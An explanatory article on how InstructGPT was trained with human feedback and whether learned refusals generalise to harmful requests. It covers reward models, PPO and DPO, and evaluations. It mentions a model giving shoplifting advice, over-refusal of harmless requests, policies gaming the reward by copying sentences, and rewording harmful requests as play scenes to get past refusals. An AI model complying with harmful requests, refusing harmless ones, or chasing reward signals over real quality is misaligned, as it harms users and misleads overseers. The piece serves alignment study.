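# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for instruction following, and whether it generalises to harmful requests

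## From predicting text to following instructions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare several outputs and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict those judgements as a numerical score, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score highly. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that it had applied the method to its language model GPT-3. The resulting models, named InstructGPT, followed written instructions far better than GPT-3 did. They also followed some instructions that most people would want a machine to decline, and one model gave detailed advice on shoplifting.

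Developers have since trained language models to refuse harmful requests. How far these refusals generalise beyond the training examples matters in practice, because nobody can list every harmful request in advance, let alone every way of phrasing it.

### What a pretrained model does

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. To generate text, the program draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

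The model acquires these probabilities during pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. Training adjusted the parameters so that the model gave a higher probability to the token that came next in each text. This procedure does not label any text as a question the model should answer.

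This causes trouble when somebody wants to use the model. GPT-3 continues the text that a user supplies, which is called the prompt. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave reporters the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported that GPT-3 might well continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), the model instead explains gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, which is probably a retelling of the same list of requests. The list is a sensible prediction, since a line like Leike's example on a web page could easily be one item in a set of exercises.

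In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. The model wrote three more requests for stories instead of a story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behaviour but did not select among the outputs, so the example shows that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

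Users could work around the problem by putting several questions with their answers before the real question, which made another answer the most likely continuation. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot prompting and typically used between 10 and 100 worked examples. Its success suggests that GPT-3 was often capable of tasks it failed to do when given only an instruction. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes the later training as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that this training used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. If that is right, the training could also have unlocked whatever GPT-3 had learned about theft or explosives.

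### From a continuation to an answer

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. For the Moon request, a labeller (a person paid to write example answers or to rank a model's answers) might write two sentences about astronauts that a small child can follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable after that prompt. After training on thousands of varied prompts, the model is likely to continue a prompt by answering it.

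However, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, imitation does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. Comparisons between answers can supply that distinction. For example, the fine-tuned model might produce two answers to the Moon request, one about orbital mechanics and one about people riding a rocket, and the labeller might prefer the one about the rocket. A reward model is trained on many such choices to give any answer to any prompt a single score, called the reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

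Researchers call the language model in this setting a policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to pick an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is the answer, and the rule is a set of probabilities over possible answers. Axios reports that after this kind of training, InstructGPT answered the Moon request with one plain sentence about people going there and sending back pictures.

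A refusal is an answer that declines the request. A labeller would rank a refusal last among replies to the Moon prompt, but many people would rank it first among replies to somebody who wants to build a bomb. The reward model must therefore learn which prompts should be refused, and it can learn this only from the training distribution, meaning the range of prompts used in training and how often each kind appears.

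### The method before InstructGPT

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes a formula for the reward, but for a task like scrambling an egg nobody knows what to write, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula and not its author. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward model on the assumption that

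P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a movement for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand.

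In the same experiments, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing the Atari game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from the agent's early play, so its rewards became unreliable once the agent played differently. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

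Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most cheerful one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. In the cheerfulness task, about 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations judges preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

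A policy that chases the score without restraint drifts into incoherent text, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The fraction compares the probability of the answer under the new policy, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ, and β sets how strongly departures from the original are penalised. This penalty is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It keeps the text fluent and the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

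Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the policy copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are seldom inaccurate, so the policy learned to copy. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign of trouble, because the labellers were evidently judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

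A year later Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this mainly through more careful labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgements throughout, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone. Ouyang and colleagues then moved from a single task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Unlike summaries, which have a fairly clear purpose, these open-ended requests have no common purpose, and some are for help with doing harm.

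### Helpful, honest and harmless

Ouyang and colleagues borrowed a standard from the AI company Anthropic that covers all requests. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information and conveys how certain it is. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help.

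These aims can conflict. Askell and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for help building a bomb to use against others. Working instructions would help that person but harm the people nearby, so protecting them means refusing the request. Askell and colleagues avoid this conflict in their short definition of helpfulness by exempting harmful requests, but in their appendix they treat it as a real conflict between people with different interests, which no answer can remove.

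In RLHF, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness arises when labellers rank responses to a harmful request. If the choice is between working instructions and a polite refusal, a labeller told to favour helpfulness will choose the instructions, while one told to favour harmlessness will choose the refusal. The reward model is trained on these choices without the reasons for them. Whoever writes the labelling guidelines has therefore decided which response to favour before training starts.

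The criteria do not settle what counts as harmful. Askell and colleagues say this varies between people and cultures and depends on who is asking and where. In a follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

### Three questions about generalisation

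Generalisation means applying learned behaviour to cases that were not in the training data. It is routine when a model trained to summarise thousands of Reddit posts summarises a new one, and harder when the material is of a different kind. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained policy on news articles, and its summaries were nearly as good as the human-written ones, even though it had not been fine-tuned on news.

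Such success is not guaranteed, because a set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose every harmful request in the training set contains the word "bomb" and every example answer to those requests is a refusal. "Decline to help people hurt others" fits these examples perfectly, and so does "decline whenever the word bomb appears". The second rule would make the model refuse a harmless request for a bath bomb recipe, which is called over-refusal, but not a request that describes an explosive device without using the word. Brown and colleagues had already warned in the GPT-3 paper that large models fine-tuned on narrow data may learn accidental regularities of this sort and do poorly outside the training distribution.

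Generalisation to harmful requests raises three questions. One is whether a model trained to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones. A model that has learned to answer requests for stories, summaries and explanations may answer a request for burglary advice in the same way, even if no labeller rewarded such an answer. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it said that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to misuse, and it called reliable refusal an open research problem.

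Another question is whether the model will also refuse harmful tasks that were absent from its training. A developer might collect examples about bombs and burglary but none about forged prescriptions. The model will refuse to help with forged prescriptions if it has learned something general about harm, but not if it has only learned a list of topics.

The remaining question is whether a model still refuses when a harmful request is reworded. For example, a user whose direct request was refused might ask for the same thing as a scene from a play. Good results on new topics do not settle this, since a model that refuses direct requests for help with every kind of crime might still help with all of them when asked indirectly.

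Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Training records show what the feedback rewarded, and human ratings and benchmarks show how the model's behaviour changed. A single published answer shows that a model can respond that way, but not that it usually does. Rewording tests give the same model a direct request and reworded versions of it, then compare the compliance rates, meaning the share of requests the model answers with substance instead of refusing. Swapping words in a request and taking measurements inside the network can indicate what triggers a refusal. To show that a particular piece of training caused a refusal to carry over, researchers have to retrain models with and without that training and compare them. Developers' reports cover the models people use, but the developers decide what to measure and publish.

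## The training record: how InstructGPT was made

OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers written by labellers, training a reward model on labellers' rankings of model outputs, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ouyang and colleagues did this for GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their appendices give most of the settings, so one can calculate how strongly the training favoured one answer over another.

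### Prompts from labellers and customers

GPT-3's customers seldom submitted plain instructions, so the researchers asked labellers to write the first ones. The labellers invented varied tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for the uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. The researchers trained an early instruction-following model on this material, and OpenAI opened it to customers in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page where they typed prompts and read the model's output, and those prompts made up most of the data for the later steps. OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. The researchers did not use prompts from customers' finished products.

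Before training, OpenAI's researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, kept at most about 200 prompts from each customer and filtered out personal information. They also put all of each customer's prompts in either the training data or the held-out data, so that no test prompt came from a customer whose other prompts had been used for training.

| Training step | Prompts by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
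|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The supervised data are less varied than their size suggests. When a labeller wrote one instruction with several worked examples, the researchers turned it into several training prompts by including different selections of the examples. The answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts written by labellers and 39 for prompts from customers.

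In the reward-model data, 46% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing such as stories or advertisements, 12% asked a general question and 11% asked for ideas. Classification, which is common in academic language benchmarks, made up under 4%, and only a small share of prompts touched on sensitive subjects. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of the instructions as English, but it makes mistakes, and the researchers think the true figure may be 99% or higher. InstructGPT had therefore been fine-tuned on very few French prompts when it was given the French request for a story about a frog.

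The customers were also unrepresentative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, which biased the list towards people the company already knew.

### Choosing the labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Some prompts would be sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates for their ability to recognise and handle such material. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political content, and the researchers compared these flags with their own. Candidates also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Lastly, candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and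 the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.

The researchers looked for candidates with 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average mark of 6 for written answers. These limits were soft because the researchers also wanted a team that could judge many topics and cultural groups, and asked candidates which ones they felt able to judge. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

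This screening selected people who were good at noticing harm, although OpenAI then instructed them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data. It also selected for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two labellers judging the same pair of answers agreed only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the data rarely show which judgements other labellers would have disputed.

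### Step 1: imitating written answers

SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining, applied to the labellers' answers. For a prompt x and a written answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log π(y|x) = −[log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + …],

where π is the model and log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11. Each adjustment of the parameters makes the labeller's answer a little more probable, however improbable it was before.

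Ouyang and colleagues trained on the supervised data for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a reason to stop because it is a sign of overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of its training examples. They continued because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving, and they chose the final version by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

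A likely reason for the mismatch is that the loss also rises when a good answer is merely worded differently from the demonstration, a weakness of imitation that Stiennon and colleagues had pointed out. The choice also means that the reward model influenced the supervised models before any reinforcement learning.

The models that went on to PPO first trained on the written answers for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The researchers had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text, and only the 10% mix stood out, though the final results did not depend much on the choice. The published comparisons between the SFT models and InstructGPT do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two also differ in how long they trained on the labellers' answers and how much pretraining text they trained on.

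### Step 2: learning to predict rankings

For each prompt in the second data set, a labeller read four to nine answers, marked each from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as harmful advice. The labeller then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. The formula for training the reward model uses only the ranking. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because K answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

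To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally produces a probability for every next token, with one that produces a single number. The main text of their paper says they started from the SFT model. The appendix says the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, mostly for historical reasons, and that other starting points gave similar results. They used the same reward model for policies of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted the rankings better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute.

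For a pair in which the labeller preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. This is the assumption Christiano and colleagues made about pairs of video clips, written in terms of the difference in scores.

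Suppose the reward model scores the answer about people riding a rocket to the Moon at 1.4 and the one about orbital mechanics at 0.4. The gap of 1.0 implies a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the rocket answer. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers the orbital mechanics answer, the loss is 1.31, and training will narrow the gap or reverse it. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way.

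The average loss is lowest when the gap between two answers' scores matches how often labellers choose each one. If 73 labellers in 100 prefer the rocket, the best gap is about 1.0. The gap therefore reflects how widely people share a preference, and only indirectly how much it matters. An answer that nearly everybody finds slightly clearer can beat its rival by a wider margin than a safe answer beats a dangerous one, if labellers disagree about the danger.

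The loss also depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would not change it, so the researchers fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own written answers averaged 0. More importantly for harmful requests, a ranking contains information only about the answers in it. If a labeller ranks six answers to a request and none is a refusal, the ranking doesn't directly show how a refusal compares with them. The reward model's score for a refusal of that request must then come from what the model learned on other prompts.

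#### Why all pairs from a prompt stay together

Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs from the rankings into one pool. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so after shuffling it can influence eight separate parameter updates. This resembles repeating the data eight times, and the reward model overfitted whenever it saw the same data more than once.

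The researchers therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaged the loss over them. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. This stopped the overfitting and also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each of the nine answers only once, and the scores could then be compared in every combination.

The researchers separately divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in the four groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to how often labellers agreed with each other. The reward models therefore learned preferences that the labellers shared, though all of them had passed the same screening.

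Most of the ranked answers used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from supervised models. A minority came from models already trained with PPO, like the policy it would later score. In principle the second and third steps can alternate, with labelers ranking the latest policy's answers to train a new reward model. This would guard against the unreliable rewards that Christiano and colleagues found in Pong.

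### Step 3: training against the score

In each episode of PPO training, the program picks a customer's prompt at random, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it and the episode ends. No user replies, and nothing a user might later do with the answer affects the reward.

The quantity to be maximised is

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

E stands for an average. The first average is over prompts x and the policy π's answers y, and the second is over passages z of pretraining text. As before, r is the reward model's score, and ρ now stands for the supervised model from which PPO started.

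The middle term is the KL penalty, with β set to 0.02. If the policy becomes 1,000 times as likely as the supervised model to give a certain answer, the penalty for that answer is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14. A score gap of 1.0 is common, so very large changes in probability can still increase the total reward.

Ouyang and colleagues tested several strengths of the penalty. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with β = 2. The best values of β were between 0.01 and 0.02.

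The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text. The researchers added it because PPO alone had made the models worse at some standard language tasks. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every episode, which doubled the training time. Raising β instead did not solve the problem, even at 100 times its normal value. They call the models trained with this term both PPO-ptx and InstructGPT.

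#### How PPO changes the policy

PPO raises the probability of answers that get a higher reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that get a lower one. The expected reward comes from the value function, another network with 6 billion parameters, which starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict the reward. The advantage, A, is the actual reward minus the predicted reward.

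For each token in a sampled answer, let w be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. PPO maximises the smaller of wA and clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) × A, where clip holds w between 0.8 and 1.2. If an answer did better than expected, raising a token's probability increases this quantity only until the token is 20% more likely than before. Each batch therefore changes the policy only slightly, and the next batch contains fresh answers from the updated policy.

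The run had 256,000 episodes in 500 batches of 512, or roughly eight sampled answers for each of about 31,000 prompts. The researchers also trained the smallest model for longer and found no benefit. They did runs with different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, and chose the final models that people rated highest.

### The policy that would maximise the reward

If the pretraining term is left out, there is an exact formula for the policy that PPO is aiming at. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short derivation, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits the result to earlier work going back to 2007. For a single prompt x, the task is to choose probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

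Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

Σ π(y|x) [log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the same as log exp(r/β). Now define a new distribution,

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes

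Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / q(y|x)) − log Z(x).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best policy is q, which is the supervised model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. The ideal policy multiplies the supervised model's odds between them by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β = 0.02, small gaps have very large effects:

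| Score gap | Chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer | Factor by which the ideal policy multiplies its odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 148 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 72 billion |
| 1.0 | 73% | 5 × 10²¹ |

Under the formula, if labellers were split almost evenly between two answers, the ideal policy would still strongly favour the more popular one. If three quarters of them preferred it, the policy would choose it almost every time. The ideal policy would therefore nearly always comply with a harmful request or nearly always refuse it, depending on which kind of answer scored slightly higher. Real models often fall between these extremes, which is one reason to ask how closely training approaches the formula.

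### Why real training can fall short

The derivation assumes that the policy can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A neural network cannot do this, because it produces all its answers with the same parameters, and adjusting them for one prompt changes its answers to others. A program also cannot simply calculate q and copy it, because there are usually far too many possible answers to compute Z(x) exactly, according to *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*. InstructGPT's answers could be up to about 1,000 tokens long.

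PPO relies on samples instead, which matters most for answers the policy almost never gives. Suppose the supervised model refuses a certain harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model would score a refusal 1.0 higher than the usual answer. The ideal policy would refuse practically every time. But the chance of seeing even one refusal in eight attempts is about 0.8%, and without one, the higher score for refusals has no direct effect on that prompt. Even with 100 such prompts in the training data, each sampled eight times, the chance of seeing any refusal is only about 55%.

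Low rewards for the usual answers do not fill this gap, because they make those answers less likely without specifying what should replace them. The policy may shift to a slightly different way of helping. It may still start to refuse because it has learned to do so on other prompts, but the formula does not guarantee this generalisation.

In SFT, a labeller can write a refusal directly into the training data, and each pass makes it more probable, even if the model would never have produced it unaided. It is therefore much easier to introduce a rare behaviour with written examples and then strengthen it with PPO than to wait for the model to produce it during PPO. InstructGPT's training largely lacked what either method needs to teach refusals, because the labellers were instructed to put helpfulness first.

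The fine-tuning also used little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two stages used 1.8% as much computation as pretraining, in line with OpenAI's announcement.

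### What the training rewarded and what the model learned

These records show fairly precisely what the training rewarded. An answer scored high if a small, screened team working under OpenAI's instructions would probably rank it above the alternatives. Anyone with the reward model could also give it a harmful request and two possible answers and see which scored higher.

It is much harder to infer what the policy learned from this reward. On a request for career advice, a policy that tries to satisfy the user and one that just writes thorough, confident, well-organised text would earn almost the same score. They might behave differently when the user requests something harmful or asks a question based on a mistake, but such prompts were too rare in the training data to distinguish them reliably.

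Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem with a harmless question about what happens when somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model then learned to score hedged answers higher in general. They could only suspect this, even though they had all the training data and had written the instructions themselves. To test it, they would have had to change the instructions, collect new rankings and train the model again.

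The models described in the paper were not quite the ones that customers used. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that the deployed versions used the same human feedback but a "similar but slightly different" training method. It later disclosed that it had trained several of them without reinforcement learning, by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Observations of those versions are therefore weak evidence about the effects of PPO.

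### What has changed since

Parts of InstructGPT's training method remain standard. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from an online course, still begins with supervised fine-tuning and reward models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines a reward model by the same pairwise loss. The main alternatives replace the reward model or the human judgement used to train it.

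Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows from the formula for the ideal policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(q(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore put the policy into the pairwise loss and train it directly on people's choices. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step, which makes training simpler and more stable.

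DPO needs preference data, whereas PPO and related methods can use any reward, including one that a program computes by checking an answer. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with a programmable grader that scores each answer. OpenAI is winding down this fine-tuning service.

Outsiders also know less about how developers collect the data. In its December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, which grades developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

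## Human ratings and benchmarks: what the training changed

To find out what InstructGPT's training had changed, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers compare the models' answers to new prompts and ran the models on public benchmarks. Most evaluations covered ordinary requests, and only one measured how the models responded to instructions that explicitly asked for something harmful.

### Preferences on ordinary requests

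The test set contained 3,196 prompts, all from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

Part of this lead comes from GPT-3's tendency to continue a prompt instead of answering it. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-3 a few-shot prefix that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for prefixes, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT still won 71% of the comparisons against this version, plus or minus 4 points. From worst to best, the overall ranking was GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the supervised models and the models trained with PPO.

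The test prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, many of which give the beginning of a text for the model to continue. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

The variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from far fewer prompts. The public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these two kinds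 of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests. A large collection of refusals could have the same weakness if it covered only a few kinds of harmful request.

According to OpenAI, labellers considered 90% of InstructGPT's answers appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 81% of GPT-3's. On tasks that require the model to use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The announcement gives 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the supervised model, so reinforcement learning may have undone some of the improvement.

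On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Automatic scoring had suggested a larger gain, from 25% to 69%, but two of the benchmark's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, pointed out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains of the models trained with PPO.

### Do other people share these preferences?

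The labellers who did the main evaluations had also produced the training data, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. To check whether other people would also prefer InstructGPT, the researchers used the same two companies to hire labellers who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the original team. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the original team.

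The reward models' results support the same conclusion, since their accuracy fell only slightly, to 69.6%, when predicting the choices of unseen labellers. Whether this is good depends on the highest accuracy anyone could reach, given how often labellers disagree with each other.

With unseen labellers, the reward models were between 3 and 14 points less accurate than the best possible predictor that does not know who is judging. That predictor always picks the answer most labellers prefer. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which puts its accuracy between 73% and 84%. If a share m of labellers prefers the more popular of two answers, two labellers picked at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², and the predictor is right with probability m. If every pair of answers were equally contested, 73% agreement would imply that m is about 0.84. If labellers were instead unanimous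 on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the predictor would be right only 73% of the time.

This is good evidence that the preferences extend to similar people doing the same job, but weaker evidence about everyone else, since both groups of labellers came from the same companies and worked for the same researchers. Labellers also had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. OpenAI said it still needed to study broader groups of users and prompts on which people disagree about what the model should do. Such prompts include many requests that might lead to harm.

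### Other languages and code

Almost all the fine-tuning data was in English, and very little of it involved code. InstructGPT nevertheless followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs. When asked in French for a story about a frog, it wrote one in French, but it answered a similar request in Swedish mostly in English. One difference is that the French prompt explicitly asked for a story in French, while the Swedish prompt did not name a language.

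The researchers also showed the models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so the models differ less than this example suggests.

Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked these prompts and did not count successes. They also report that the model often replies in English to instructions in other languages. The model did have some supervision outside English, since the data included a few prompts in at least 20 other languages, including French and Swedish. Labellers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple ones.

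Still, the examples suggest that InstructGPT had learned a fairly general ability to follow instructions, which it could apply to skills acquired in pretraining. Those skills did not necessarily improve. On a standard test of French-to-English translation, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-3 scored 39.9 and InstructGPT scored 36.8 when given 15 worked examples in the prompt. InstructGPT was apparently more likely to follow instructions in French, even though it had become slightly worse at translating French.

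The habit of following instructions was general enough that it could also extend to harmful ones, but caution did not always spread in the same way. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied with several theories, some of which it attributed to experts. They suspect that it accepted the premise because few training prompts contained a false one. The model had learned to answer questions in general, but not to notice when it should challenge one instead. Later rewording tests address whether a refusal learned in English carries over to other languages.

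### Harm in answers to ordinary requests

Early in the project, labellers marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this rating because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Offensive text could do harm in a chatbot, for example, but might be useful for training a filter to detect it. The labellers saw only what a customer had typed into the Playground, which seldom showed how the answer would be used.

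Labellers instead used narrower categories, recording whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, encouraged violence or self-harm, or gave harmful advice. Such answers were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 in any category. OpenAI describes sexual, violent, denigrating and abusive content as equally uncommon in both models' output.

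With events this rare, even a large change is hard to detect. Suppose GPT-3 gave harmful advice in 1% of its answers and InstructGPT in 0.5%. If labellers rated 1,000 answers from each model, they would find, on average, 10 cases from GPT-3 and 5 from InstructGPT, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that size.

A larger problem is that these rates combine how often people ask for something harmful with how often the model complies. If one prompt in 1,000 asked for help with a crime, and training raised the compliance rate from 30% to 90%, the share of all answers that help with a crime would rise only from 0.03% to 0.09%. The test set would contain about three such requests, far too few to measure a compliance rate.

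The number of harmful requests is unknown. Labellers marked 5% to 7% of the reward model's prompts as having sensitive content, but that category is much broader than requests for harm, and Ouyang and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the test prompts.

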